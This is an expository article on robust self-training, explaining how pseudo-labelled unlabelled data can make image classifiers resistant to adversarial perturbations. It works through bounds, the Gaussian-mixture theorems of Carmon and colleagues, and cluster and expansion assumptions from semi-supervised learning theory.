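# Robust self-training on unlabelled data: guarantees against adversarial perturbation and the assumptions they need

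## What is robust self-training, and what would a guarantee for it promise?

Robust self-training is a machine-learning method that uses unlabelled data to make classifiers resistant to small, deliberately harmful changes to their inputs. A classifier is a function, learned from examples, that assigns each input, such as an image, to one of a fixed set of classes. Labelled examples are expensive because a person usually has to label each one, whereas anyone can collect unlabelled images from the web in large numbers. In robust self-training, an ordinary classifier guesses labels for the unlabelled data, and a second classifier then learns from those guesses to resist the harmful changes.

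Robust self-training addresses a weakness that Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They made a network misclassify an image by adding a hardly perceptible perturbation, which they found by maximising the network's prediction error. The same perturbation could also make a second network, trained on different data, misclassify the image. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) gave a fast way to make such inputs, which shifts every coordinate of the input by the same tiny amount, each in the direction that raises the loss (the numerical penalty for a bad prediction). One network misclassified 89.4% of the inputs made this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%. Researchers are still studying the problem. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) starts from the same observation,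 that two pictures which look identical to a human can receive different labels.

A precise treatment begins with what the attacker may do. The perturbation set B(x) contains all inputs that an attacker may substitute for x. Usually it is a ball, the set of points within distance r of x in some norm; in a common image test, the attacker may change each pixel value by at most 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The definitions below require only that x itself belongs to B(x). For a classifier f and a random input x with true label y, three probabilities matter:

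err(f) = P( f(x) ≠ y )

rob(f) = P( f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ in B(x) )

inc(f) = P( f(x′) ≠ f(x) for some x′ in B(x) )

These are the standard error, the robust error and the inconsistency. The robust error measures how often the classifier fails to predict the label of x everywhere in B(x), which is reasonable only if B(x) is small enough that the true class does not change inside it. The inconsistency does not involve the true label y, and much of the theory of robust self-training builds on this fact.

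The usual way to lower the robust error is adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, choose the classifier's parameters to minimise the average, over the data, of the largest loss that any x′ in B(x) can produce. They approximate this largest loss by projected gradient descent, which takes repeated small steps that raise the loss and returns to B(x) whenever a step leaves it. This works very well on training data but much less well on new data. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues (2019), in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?*, point out that on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the classifier of Mądry and colleagues withstands attack on nearly all its training images but on only 46% of test images. Such a gap suggests a shortage of data, and unlabelled data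 are cheaper to collect than labelled data.

### The algorithm

Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, state robust self-training in three steps.

1. Train a first classifier, the teacher, on the labelled examples by minimising a standard loss.
2. Use the teacher's prediction on each unlabelled input as that input's pseudo-label.
3. Train a second classifier, the student, by minimising a robust loss summed over the labelled examples, plus w times the same robust loss summed over the pseudo-labelled ones.

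The weight w lets the user count true labels more than pseudo-labels. Carmon and colleagues adapt their robust loss from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019). This loss is the standard loss plus a penalty, which is β times the largest shift in the predicted class probabilities that any x′ in B(x) can cause. The shift is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The penalty doesn't use labels, so a wrong pseudo-label can do harm only through the standard part of the loss.

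The teacher does not need to be robust. It labels only unperturbed inputs, so only its standard error matters, and robust training would probably increase that error. Uesato and colleagues quote an accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images of 87% for an adversarially trained classifier and 96% for ordinary ones. The student does need robust training, because it will be attacked. When Carmon and colleagues trained the student with a standard loss too, it classified 96.4% of clean test images correctly but none under their strongest attack.

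Self-training is much older than its robust form. Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Training*, count it among the earliest methods of semi-supervised learning, the branch of machine learning that combines labelled and unlabelled data, and their survey goes back to a scheme by Scudder. In the classical form, a classifier labels only the inputs on which it is most confident, retrains and repeats, because labelling everything at once would merely reproduce the first classifier. Robust self-training does label everything at once, but the student differs from the first classifier because it minimises a different loss. In 2019, four groups independently proposed using unlabelled data for robustness. Carmon and colleagues and Uesato and colleagues proposed nearly identical algorithms, and the latter added a variant in which the classifier supplies its own targets during training. Zhai,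 Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, likewise treat the current model's predictions as true labels at every step. Najafi, Maeda and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness to Adversarial Perturbations in Learning from Incomplete Data*, use soft labels (probabilities over the classes) and an attacker who shifts the whole data distribution. The other three groups also prove that, in a simple Gaussian model, unlabelled inputs can replace the extra labels that robustness requires. *Robust Alignment* (2026), a paper on adversarial training, builds on this result.

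### Two elementary bounds

Some of what a student can and cannot achieve follows from the definitions alone, before any assumption about the data. Write t for the teacher and f for the student, and let rob(f; t) be the student's robust error against the pseudo-labels, that is, the probability that f(x′) ≠ t(x) for some x′ in B(x). Then

(A)  rob(f) ≤ rob(f; t) + err(t).

If the student makes a robust error on an input x, then f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ in B(x). If the teacher labelled x correctly, then t(x) = y, so f(x′) ≠ t(x) and x counts towards rob(f; t). If the teacher labelled x incorrectly, x counts towards err(t). Every robust error therefore counts towards at least one of these two terms, so rob(f) ≤ rob(f; t) + err(t). Exchanging y and t(x) in the argument gives the reverse inequality, rob(f; t) ≤ rob(f) + err(t).

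Suppose that the teacher mislabels 8 inputs out of 100, and that the student departs from the pseudo-label somewhere in B(x) on 15. By (A), the student makes at most 23 robust errors. It makes exactly 23 if the two groups do not overlap, because it then copies all 8 of the teacher's mistakes and adds 15 of its own. At the other extreme, the student gives the true label throughout B(x) on all 8 inputs that the teacher mislabelled. Then 8 of its 15 departures are corrections, and only the other 7 are robust errors. The count of 15 is the same in both cases, so training against pseudo-labels cannot distinguish them.

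Applying the inequality in both directions gives something more useful. Let f* be the classifier with the lowest robust error among those the student could have become, and suppose that training succeeds in minimising the robust error against pseudo-labels. Then

rob(f) ≤ rob(f; t) + err(t) ≤ rob(f*; t) + err(t) ≤ rob(f*) + 2 err(t).

If f* makes 5 robust errors per 100 examples and the teacher makes 8 standard errors per 100, the student makes at most 21 robust errors per 100. This bound does not depend on the teacher's robust error, which could be 100 out of 100. That is the formal reason for training the teacher in the standard way.

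The right-hand side of (A), however, is never smaller than err(t). In the best case, where rob(f; t) = 0, the student agrees with the teacher on every input and repeats each of its 8 mistakes, so its robust error is exactly 8. The student can be far more robust than its teacher, but (A) alone never gives it a lower error than the teacher has on clean inputs. A blog post by the Stanford AI Lab describes a similar limit in training. A student with no regularisation (no penalty besides the one for misfitting labels) can drive its loss to zero by scaling up the teacher's scores, without moving the boundary between the classes. Doing better requires a reason why correct pseudo-labels should prevail over wrong ones nearby, and Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*, find one in an assumption about the data called expansion.

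(A) is also a worst-case bound, so results in practice can be better. When Uesato and colleagues gave random wrong labels to half the examples, robust accuracy fell by less than 10%, although (A) would have allowed it to collapse.

The other bound concerns a single classifier and does not mention a teacher:

(B)  max{ err(f), inc(f) } ≤ rob(f) ≤ err(f) + inc(f).

A standard error is always a robust error, because x belongs to B(x). An inconsistency is always a robust error too, because if f(x′) and f(x) differ, they cannot both equal y. This proves the left half. For the right half, suppose that f makes a robust error at x. If f(x) ≠ y, that is a standard error. If f(x) = y, then some x′ in B(x) has f(x′) ≠ y = f(x), which is an inconsistency. The robust errors are therefore exactly the inputs on which the classifier is wrong, inconsistent, or both. For two classes, Zhang and colleagues write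 this as an exact sum of standard error and "boundary error", which counts only the inconsistent inputs that the classifier gets right when nobody perturbs them.

With 10 standard errors and 30 inconsistent inputs out of 100, the robust error lies between 30 and 40. If 6 inputs are both wrong and inconsistent, it is 34. Zhang and colleagues also construct a case in which standard error is no guide whatever. They cut the interval from 0 to 1 into segments as wide as the perturbation radius and let the two classes alternate from one segment to the next. The classifier that labels every point correctly has standard error 0, yet an attacker can push any point across a border, so inconsistency and robust error are both 100%. The classifier that always answers "positive" has inconsistency 0 and robust error 50%, all of it standard error. (This is a distribution for which B(x) is too large, in the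 sense that the true label itself changes within it.)

The upper half of (B) explains why unlabelled data should help, because only one of its two terms needs labels. Uesato and colleagues and Zhai and colleagues both start from this observation. Anyone who can search B(x) thoroughly can estimate the other term, inconsistency, from unlabelled inputs. For a classifier fixed in advance, 10,000 random inputs give an estimate within 1.4 percentage points of the true value with 95% confidence, by Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the error of an average.

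If a two-class classifier has a standard error of 10%, swapping its outputs raises the error to 90% but leaves its inconsistency unchanged. No amount of unlabelled data will reveal which version is correct. For this reason, Wei and colleagues measure error only up to a renaming of the classes when they consider learning with no labels. Najafi and colleagues make the more general point that unlabelled data are useless for classification without a prior assumption linking inputs to labels. In robust self-training, the labelled examples must supply the correctness through the teacher, but the hope is that they need not supply the consistency as well.

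### Guarantees for a distribution, a sample and an input

The theorems and tests in this field give three kinds of guarantee, and it is easy to overinterpret any of them.

A population guarantee describes the classifier that would result if the learner could minimise its objective over the entire data distribution, as though it had infinitely many unlabelled inputs and a perfect optimiser. Wei and colleagues' theorem, which bounds a student's error in terms of its teacher's, has this form. The idealisation separates what the data must be like from how much of it the learner has. Expansion, for instance, concerns how the neighbourhoods of inputs overlap, and Wei and colleagues expect it to hold for a distribution but not for a training set, whose points lie too far apart. Their theorem bounds standard error, so a bound on robust error also requires (B) and a figure for inconsistency.

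A finite-sample guarantee gives a number of examples that is enough. *A Characterization of Semi-Supervised Adversarially Robust PAC Learnability* (Attias, Hanneke and Mansour, 2022) defines such a guarantee in terms of a target error τ and a failure probability δ. The theorem gives numbers of labelled and unlabelled examples that suffice for robust error at most τ with probability above 1 − δ. The failure probability is needed because a random sample can always be unrepresentative. Such results are harder to prove than the estimate from 10,000 inputs above, because training adapts the classifier to the same inputs on which one would like to measure it. Wei and colleagues handle this with a bound that holds for all networks of a given form at once. Under this bound, inconsistency over the distribution is at most the share of training inputs on which the network has a small margin across its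 layers, plus terms that shrink about as fast as 1/√n for n unlabelled inputs. A small margin means, roughly, that slight disturbances to all the layers together could change the prediction. The general theorem of Zhai and colleagues is only partly a finite-sample result. It treats accuracy with a finite labelled sample but leaves inconsistency as an average over the whole distribution, so it does not give the number of unlabelled inputs needed.

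A certificate applies to one classifier at one input. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, replace a classifier by its majority vote under Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added to the input x. If there are two classes and the winning class receives a share p of the votes, the vote provably cannot change within Euclidean distance σΦ⁻¹(p) of x, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, this radius is about 0.58. In practice one has to estimate p by sampling, so the certificate has a small probability of failure. It requires no assumptions about the data or the classifier's training, and Carmon and colleagues use it to certify students trained on noisy inputs. But it guarantees only that the prediction is constant within the radius, not that it is correct, and each new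 input needs its own certificate.

A classifier that withstands one attack may still fail against a stronger one, so withstanding an attack does not provide any of these guarantees. Cohen and colleagues recall that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked sound. Attacks are still useful alongside certificates, because together they bound how often a classifier is inconsistent, without needing labels. Suppose that on 100 unlabelled inputs an attack within B(x) changes a classifier's prediction on 30, while certificates for the same classifier and the same B(x) cover 55. The classifier is then inconsistent on at least 30 inputs and at most 45. If it also mislabels 10 of the 100, which only labels can show, (B) places its robust errors between 30 and 55.

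## Why can unlabelled data replace the extra labels that robustness demands?

Inequality (A) alone never guarantees that a student's error is lower than its teacher's error on clean inputs. But in one simple model of data, a teacher that mislabels a third of its inputs provably yields a student with a robust error below one in a thousand. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues introduced the model in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (2018) to show that robustness can require many more examples than ordinary accuracy does. In 2019, Carmon, Uesato, Zhai and colleagues used it to show that almost none of the extra examples need labels.

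### The Gaussian model

Each input x has d numerical features. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and

x = yμ + ξ,

where μ is a fixed vector that the learner does not know, and ξ is Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each feature, independent across features. The inputs therefore form two round clouds, one around μ and one around −μ. The attacker may change every feature by at most ε, so B(x) is a ball of radius ε in the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest change to any single feature.

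A linear classifier has a weight vector θ and predicts the sign of the score θ·x. The prediction is right when yθ·x is positive. This quantity is normally distributed with mean θ·μ and standard deviation σ‖θ‖, where ‖θ‖ is the Euclidean length of θ. The attacker does the most damage by moving each feature by ε in the direction that lowers yθ·x. This takes ε|θⱼ| off for feature j, and ε‖θ‖₁ in total, where ‖θ‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Hence

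err(f) = Q( θ·μ / σ‖θ‖ )

rob(f) = Q( (θ·μ − ε‖θ‖₁) / σ‖θ‖ )

where Q(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds t. Let s = θ·μ / σ‖θ‖ be the classifier's signal ratio. Because ‖θ‖₁ is at most √d‖θ‖, the robust error is at most Q(s − ε√d/σ). If s exceeds ε√d/σ by 3.1, the robust error is at most one in a thousand.

Carmon and colleagues choose the parameters so that a good classifier exists but is hard to find. They set ‖μ‖² = d, σ² = √(n₀d) and ε < 1/2, where n₀ is the number of labels that gives reasonable standard accuracy and d is much larger than n₀. The weight vector θ = μ has the highest possible signal ratio, (d/n₀)^¼, and an attack reduces that ratio by at most a fraction ε. A learner who knew μ would therefore make almost no standard or robust errors.

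For example, if n₀ = 10, d = 10¹⁰ and ε = 0.25, the noise in each feature has a standard deviation of about 562, while the entries of μ have a typical size of 1. A single feature is therefore almost useless on its own, but all ten billion together give a signal ratio of up to 178, of which an attack can remove at most 44.5.

### How many labels robustness needs

Multiplying a labelled input by its label gives yx = μ + yξ, which is a noisy copy of μ. The obvious learning rule is to average these copies over n labelled examples and use the result as the weight vector:

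θ = (1/n) Σ yᵢxᵢ

Averaging reduces the noise variance in each weight to σ²/n. In high dimension θ·μ is then close to d, and ‖θ‖² is close to d + dσ²/n, so

1/s² ≈ √(n₀/d) + n₀/n.

With n = n₀ = 10 in the example, s is almost exactly 1 and the standard error is about 16%. Carmon and colleagues state more generally that n₀ labels give a standard error of at most 1/3. The weights are almost pure noise. Most of this noise cancels out in the score of a clean input, but an attacker can exploit every weight, whether it carries signal or noise. Here the attack subtracts about 35 from a signal ratio of 1, so the same classifier has a robust error of almost 100%.

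More labels solve the problem. Carmon and colleagues prove that 4n₀·ε²√(d/n₀) labels reduce the averaging rule's expected robust error to one in a thousand. Since n₀√(d/n₀) = σ², the number of labels is 4ε²σ², or about 79,000 in the example.

Schmidt and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of labels that any learning rule needs. In Carmon and colleagues' notation, if a learner has at most ε²σ²/(8 log d) labelled examples, its expected robust error is at least ½(1 − 1/d), whatever kind of classifier it produces and however much computation it uses. This is close to chance level, since a classifier that always answers +1 has a robust error of 1/2. In the example, the theorem shows that 107 labels or fewer are not enough. The two theorems don't settle whether a number between 107 and 79,000 would be enough, because their bounds differ by a factor of 32 log d.

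The proof treats μ as random, with each entry drawn from a standard normal distribution. After seeing n examples, a learner can use Bayes' rule to compute the posterior distribution of μ, which is also normal, with a mean z that depends on the examples. Given what the learner knows, a new positive input comes from a Gaussian distribution centred at z, and a new negative input from the same distribution centred at −z. If every entry of z is smaller than ε in absolute value, the attacker can subtract z from each positive input and add z to each negative one. The two distributions are then identical, so any classifier is wrong half the time on average.

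With few examples, z is small because the noise leaves most entries of μ nearly unknown. After 107 examples, an entry of z has a standard deviation of 0.018, and the largest of the ten billion entries is about 0.12, well within the attacker's limit of 0.25. The attacker needs only one perturbation for each class, and it works against every learner trained on the same examples.

This lower bound is an average over random choices of μ, so it shows that hard cases exist, but a learner who knew beforehand that only a few features matter might need fewer labels. The gap between the number of labels needed for robustness and for accuracy also depends on the strength of the attack. In Schmidt and colleagues' version of the model, a single label is enough for both when ε is below ¼d^(−¼).

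### Why imperfect pseudo-labels are enough

An unlabelled input is also a noisy copy of μ, but its sign is unknown, so the teacher predicts it. A correct prediction adds a copy of μ to the sum, and a wrong one adds a copy of −μ, which cancels a correct one. If the teacher is right on 84 inputs out of 100, the sum contains a net 84 − 16 = 68 copies of μ, along with the noise from all 100 inputs. The signal is weaker than with true labels, but it still grows faster than the noise as more inputs are added.

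In Carmon and colleagues' theorem, the teacher applies the averaging rule to n ≥ n₀ labelled examples, and the student applies the same rule to ñ pseudo-labelled inputs alone. If ñ is at least 288ε²σ², the student's expected robust error is at most one in a thousand.

The proof begins by splitting the student's weight vector into signal and noise. With ỹᵢ for the pseudo-label of input i and yᵢ for its unknown true label,

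θ = γμ + δ, where γ = (1/ñ) Σ ỹᵢyᵢ and δ = (1/ñ) Σ ỹᵢξᵢ.

The number γ is the correlation between pseudo-labels and true labels, which equals 1 minus twice the share of wrong pseudo-labels. With high probability, the teacher's standard error is at most 1/3. If so, by Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that more than 5/12 of the sample's pseudo-labels are wrong is at most e^(−ñ/72). So γ is almost certainly at least 1/6, which is all the proof requires of the pseudo-labels.

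The noise term δ needs more care, because the teacher computes each pseudo-label from an input that contains the noise ξᵢ. The pseudo-label and the noise are therefore not independent, and averaging might not remove the noise. But the teacher is linear, so its prediction depends only on the input's component along the teacher's weight vector. In the d − 1 perpendicular directions, the noise is independent of the pseudo-label, and averaging reduces its variance to σ²/ñ as usual. Along the weight vector, some noise remains however large ñ becomes, but its size is at most about σ, which is much smaller than the signal γ‖μ‖. In the example, even a correlation of 1/6 gives a signal of about 17,000, while σ is 562.

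Putting the pieces together gives, apart from a correction that vanishes as d/n₀ grows,

1/s² ≤ √(n₀/d) + 72n₀/ñ.

This is the formula for labelled data with n replaced by ñ/72. A factor of 36 comes from allowing γ to be as low as 1/6, and a factor of 2 from a loose bound on the noise. Substituting ñ = 288ε²σ² shows that s is at least √2 times ε√d/σ, the most that an attack can remove. The remainder grows with d/n₀, so the robust error tends to zero.

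In the example, the theorem requires 10 labels and about 5.7 million unlabelled inputs instead of 79,000 labels. Like Carmon and colleagues' result for labelled data, it also requires ε²√(d/n₀) to exceed a constant that they do not specify. Here that quantity is about 1,976, which is large, but we can't check whether it meets the condition without knowing the constant.

The figure of 5.7 million is also far too pessimistic. Using the typical value of γ instead of its worst case changes the second term of the formula to n₀/(γ²ñ). The averaging rule then needs about 24,000 true labels to reach a robust error of one in a thousand, and a student needs 1/γ² times as many pseudo-labels. The table gives approximate results for teachers of different quality, with the other parameters as before.

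| Teacher's standard error | Correlation γ | Unlabelled inputs the student needs |
|---|---|---|
| 16% (trained on 10 labels) | 0.68 | 52,000 |
| 38% (trained on 1 label) | 0.25 | 400,000 |
| 45% | 0.10 | 2.4 million |
| 50% | 0 | no number is enough |
| 60% | −0.20 | no number is enough |

The last two rows show why the correlation must be positive. At γ = 0 the copies of μ cancel out, and for a large sample only the noise in the teacher's direction remains. The student then converges to the teacher and is no better than chance on clean inputs. When γ is negative, the student converges to something close to −μ. A teacher that is wrong on 60% of inputs thus produces a student that is wrong on nearly all of them, and more unlabelled data makes this more certain. This could happen if the learner had a single labelled example and its label was wrong.

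Unlabelled inputs can replace all but the few labels that the teacher needs, but Schmidt and colleagues' lower bound still applies to the total number of examples. This is because a learner with n labelled and ñ unlabelled examples has no more information than one with n + ñ labelled examples.

The theorem explains why pseudo-labels can stand in for labels, but not why the student's loss has to be robust in practice. Neither the teacher nor the student in the theorem is trained robustly. Both are plain averages, and the student becomes robust only because it becomes extremely accurate. Carmon and colleagues note that standard and robust accuracy go together in this model, since a linear classifier with a high enough signal ratio has both. This does not carry over to neural networks, where their student trained with a standard loss failed under attack.

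### How far the labels can be reduced

Uesato and colleagues analyse the same two-stage average. With ‖μ‖² = d and σ at most d^¼/32, they prove that one labelled example and cε²√d unlabelled inputs give a robust error of at most 1% with high probability, where c is a fixed constant. The number of unlabelled inputs grows with d and ε exactly as in Carmon and colleagues' theorem. One label is enough because the noise is so much weaker that a teacher trained on one example makes practically no standard errors, so γ is close to 1. Carmon and colleagues' result is more informative about self-training because it covers a teacher that is often wrong.

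In this model, Zhai and colleagues use principal component analysis (PCA) instead of pseudo-labels. PCA finds the direction in which the unlabelled inputs are most spread out, which is the unit vector v that maximises the sum of (v·xᵢ)². The noise is equally large in every direction, but the distance between the two clouds adds spread only along μ, so v is close to μ/‖μ‖ or its negative. A single labelled example then determines the sign. With high probability, the resulting classifier has a robust error of at most 1% for ε up to 1/2.

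This method shows most clearly that the labels are needed only for the sign of μ, which is one bit of information. The distribution of the inputs determines μ up to its sign, so unlabelled inputs are enough to learn everything else a robust classifier needs, including the ten billion weights in the example.

The guarantee for PCA is weaker, however, because Zhai and colleagues require a number of unlabelled inputs of order d, while the pseudo-labelling theorems require only order √d. For d = 10¹⁰, that means billions of inputs rather than, at most, millions. The larger requirement may be an artefact of their proof. The lemma that locates v has two conditions on the number of inputs, and although one explicitly requires more than d, a number of order √d would satisfy the other. Carmon and colleagues remark that PCA and another classical method, expectation–maximisation, can also exploit unlabelled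 data here, and that their own procedure resembles two steps of expectation–maximisation.

### Which parts of the result depend on the model

Some features of the model turn out to be conveniences. The two classes need not be equally common, since Carmon and colleagues' upper bounds hold for any class proportions. Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data*, also drop the requirement that the clouds lie symmetrically about the origin, by having the learner estimate the midpoint as well as the direction. Nor do they need Gaussian noise. It is enough that the tails of the distribution fall off at least as fast as Gaussian ones, along with a technical condition on how the features depend on one another. The price is a factor of log d in the number of unlabelled inputs, while the number of labels remains constant. (Their main subject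 is unlabelled data from another source. Carmon and colleagues likewise show that irrelevant inputs raise the number needed without defeating the method.)

The combination of round noise and a very strong signal matters more. Dan, Wei and Ravikumar (2020), in *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification*, study labelled data with noise of any covariance (its spread in each direction and the correlations between features) and a wide range of perturbation sets. They measure difficulty by an adversarial signal-to-noise ratio r, which describes how far apart the two clouds remain after the attacker pushes them as close together as possible. The best achievable robust error is Q(r/2). With n labels, their estimator's robust error exceeds this by order r·e^(−r²/8)·d/n, and they prove that no estimator can do substantially better in the worst case.

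Their analysis also reveals a flaw in the averaging rule. As the sample grows, the average converges to μ, which gives the best standard classifier but usually not the best robust one. When the noise is equal in every direction and the attacker can move each feature by up to ε, the best robust classifier shrinks every entry of μ towards zero by ε, so it ignores features whose mean is within ε of zero. These features help on clean inputs, but the attacker can reverse them.

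Dan and colleagues simulate a case with 50 features, σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, in which one feature carries a strong signal and the other 49 have a mean of exactly 0.1. If the strong feature has a mean of 1.1, the formula for the robust error gives 16% for the classifier that uses only this feature and 20% for the classifier with weights μ. A student that simply averages would not close this gap of 4 percentage points with any amount of data, labelled or not. In Carmon and colleagues' setting the same flaw is harmless, because the signal is so strong that even the wrong classifier makes almost no robust errors. When the signal is weaker, a learner needs a rule that takes the attack into account.

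Xing, Song and Cheng (2022), in *Unlabeled Data Help*, analyse such a rule, in which adversarial training on pseudo-labelled data follows a standard first stage. Their results are less favourable to unlabelled data, mainly because they study the opposite regime, where examples greatly outnumber features. They ask how fast the best possible learner approaches the lowest achievable robust error in the worst case. Ordinary unlabelled inputs improve this only by a constant factor and leave the rate unchanged. The worst case is also taken over a broad family of distributions, including some where the inputs alone carry no information about where the boundary lies, whereas in the Gaussian model the inputs determine the boundary up to a sign.

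In Xing and colleagues' simulation of a Gaussian model with 5 features and 100 labelled examples, training on the labels alone gave a robust error about 1 percentage point above the optimum. Adding 500 inputs with ordinary pseudo-labels left an excess of 0.97 points, and adding 20,000 still left 0.91, whereas the same 20,000 inputs with true labels reduced it to 0.05. Carmon and colleagues' proof suggests that the small number of features is the reason. The noise that remains in the teacher's own direction is negligible when billions of features supply the signal, but with 5 features it is comparable to the signal, so the student inherits much of its teacher's error. Xing and colleagues reduced the excess to 0.21 points with better pseudo-labels. They used unlabelled inputs that came with extra attributes, and trained a model to predict these attributes before training it on the labels.

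The gap between standard and robust learning is specific to certain distributions. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) finds it again in simplified transformers that learn from labelled examples in their input, without any change to their weights. In a Gaussian model where the attack almost cancels the signal, one labelled example is enough to come close to the best standard error, but coming equally close to the best robust error takes on the order of √d examples. By contrast, *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that, in the worst case over all distributions, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more labels than standard learning.

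Schmidt and colleagues also give a distribution on which robustness need not require extra labels. In this second model, each feature is either +1 or −1 and agrees with the class slightly more often than not. One label again suffices for a low standard error, and linear classifiers again need many more for robustness. But a classifier that first rounds every feature to the nearer of +1 and −1 undoes any attack with ε below 1, so it is also robust after a single label, and there are no extra labels for unlabelled data to replace. Rounding also greatly reduced the number of examples needed for robustness on MNIST, a set of nearly black-and-white images of handwritten digits, but made no significant difference on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10.

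The hardest assumption to give up is that each class forms a single cloud, so that one straight boundary separates the two. If the positive class instead consists of two clouds around a and −a, and the negative class of two clouds around b and −b, all equally common, then the average of yx is zero and the averaging rule learns nothing even from unlimited true labels. More flexible classifiers can handle such data, but the proof does not apply to them. It relies on the teacher being linear, which confines the teacher's influence on the noise to a single direction, and on the student being an average, which cannot fit the wrong pseudo-labels one by one as a neural network can.

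## When does a student correct its teacher's mistakes?

A student that fits every pseudo-label reproduces all its teacher's mistakes. To do better, it needs evidence against the wrong pseudo-labels. Without more true labels, that evidence can only come from the pseudo-labels of similar inputs. Whether these are mostly right depends on how the inputs of each class are connected to one another, which older theory describes in terms of clusters and newer theory in terms of expansion.

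### The cluster assumption and its price

The cluster assumption is that inputs joined by a region of high data density share a label. Rigollet (2007) formalized it in *Generalization error bounds in semi-supervised classification under the cluster assumption*. The clusters are the separate connected regions where the data density is at least a chosen level λ, and the assumption is that the more probable label is the same throughout each cluster. A class may consist of several clusters.

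A learner who knew the clusters could take a majority vote among the labelled examples in each one. Let δⱼ be the probability of cluster j times the average lead of its majority label over the other label. Rigollet proves that with n labels, the vote's expected error within the clusters exceeds the lowest achievable error by at most

2 Σ δⱼ e^(−nδⱼ²/2).

Suppose there are two equally common clusters and 90% of the labels in each agree. The lead is 0.8 and δⱼ is 0.4, so the excess error is at most 2.9% with 50 labels and 0.05% with 100. Without unlabelled data, the excess typically falls only as a power of n, between 1/√n and 1/n. *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), a survey of such results, points out that the analysis does not hold uniformly over all distributions. The exponential rate becomes arbitrarily slow as the labels in a cluster approach an even split.

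Finding the clusters can take a very large number of unlabelled inputs. Rigollet estimates the density from m unlabelled inputs, which adds a second error term. For a density that has a bounded slope and does not flatten out at level λ, this term shrinks about as fast as m^(−1/(d+2)), where d is the number of features. Halving it takes 2^(d+2) times as many inputs. With 10 features, that factor is 4,096. With the 3,072 features of a CIFAR-10 image, it has 926 digits. Outside the clusters, where the density is below λ, unlabelled inputs do not help.

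*Unlabeled data* (Singh, Nowak and Zhu, 2009) shows that a learner can tell two clusters apart only if the gap between them is wider than the typical spacing between inputs, up to constants and logarithms. If m inputs with d features fill a cube with sides of length 1, this spacing is about m^(−1/d). Unlabelled inputs therefore help when the gap is too narrow to detect with the labelled inputs but wide enough to detect with the unlabelled ones. With 10 features, the spacing is about 0.50 for 1,000 labelled inputs and 0.25 for a million unlabelled inputs, so a thousandfold increase in data only halves the narrowest detectable gap. In the favourable case, error falls exponentially with the number of labels, but only if the number of unlabelled inputs grows exponentially too.

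Both methods reconstruct the clusters point by point, so the sample must contain a chain of close neighbours through every cluster. A method that fits a classifier from a limited family may not need such a chain.

### From co-training to expansion

Expansion entered semi-supervised learning through co-training, a method related to self-training for inputs with two parts, each sufficient to determine the label. A web page, for example, has its own text and the text of the links that point to it. A classifier for one part labels the inputs it is confident about, a classifier for the other part learns from those labels, and the two then swap roles.

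Co-training makes progress only if some inputs have exactly one confident classifier. *Co-Training and Expansion* (Balcan, Blum and Yang, 2005) turns this requirement into an assumption about the positive class. Whatever the two classifiers are confident about, the probability that exactly one is confident must be at least a fixed fraction h of the smaller of the probability that both are confident and the probability that neither is. If the initial classifiers cover a share p of the positive class, co-training then reaches target error τ in O((1/h)(log(1/τ) + 1/p)) rounds.

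Earlier analyses assumed that the two parts are independent given the label, or nearly so. This assumption is so strong that a single round is enough. Expansion allows much sparser connections between the parts. Suppose each part of the input falls into one of many clusters, and each cluster in one part occurs with only three clusters in the other. A label can still spread through the whole class if the links between clusters form a well-connected graph.

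However, the proof requires classifiers that are never wrong when they are confident. Balcan and colleagues treat mistakes only heuristically, by letting a small share of the links join the two classes. In their simulations, accuracy rises from round to round on the positive class but falls on the negative class, because the positive label spreads to negative examples through these links. A theorem for robust self-training has to allow for mistakes, since the teacher labels every input and is often wrong.

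Wei and colleagues allow for them, and replace the two parts of an input by two neighbouring inputs. Two inputs are neighbours if an attacker could turn both into the same point:

N(x) = { x′ : B(x) and B(x′) have a point in common }

If B(x) is a ball of radius r, the neighbours of x are the inputs within 2r of it. The neighbourhood N(V) of a set V contains all neighbours of its members. Write Pᵢ for the distribution of inputs in class i. The data satisfy (a, c)-expansion if, for every class i and every set V with Pᵢ(V) ≤ a,

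Pᵢ(N(V)) ≥ min{ c·Pᵢ(V), 1 }.

The other assumption is separation, which means that the true labelling has an inconsistency of at most ν, that is, the true label changes within B(x) with probability at most ν. Expansion lets correct labels spread within a class, and separation limits how far they spread into other classes. A dumbbell-shaped class, with two large lumps joined by a thin bridge, expands poorly at a = 1/2 because the neighbourhood of one lump contains little of the other.

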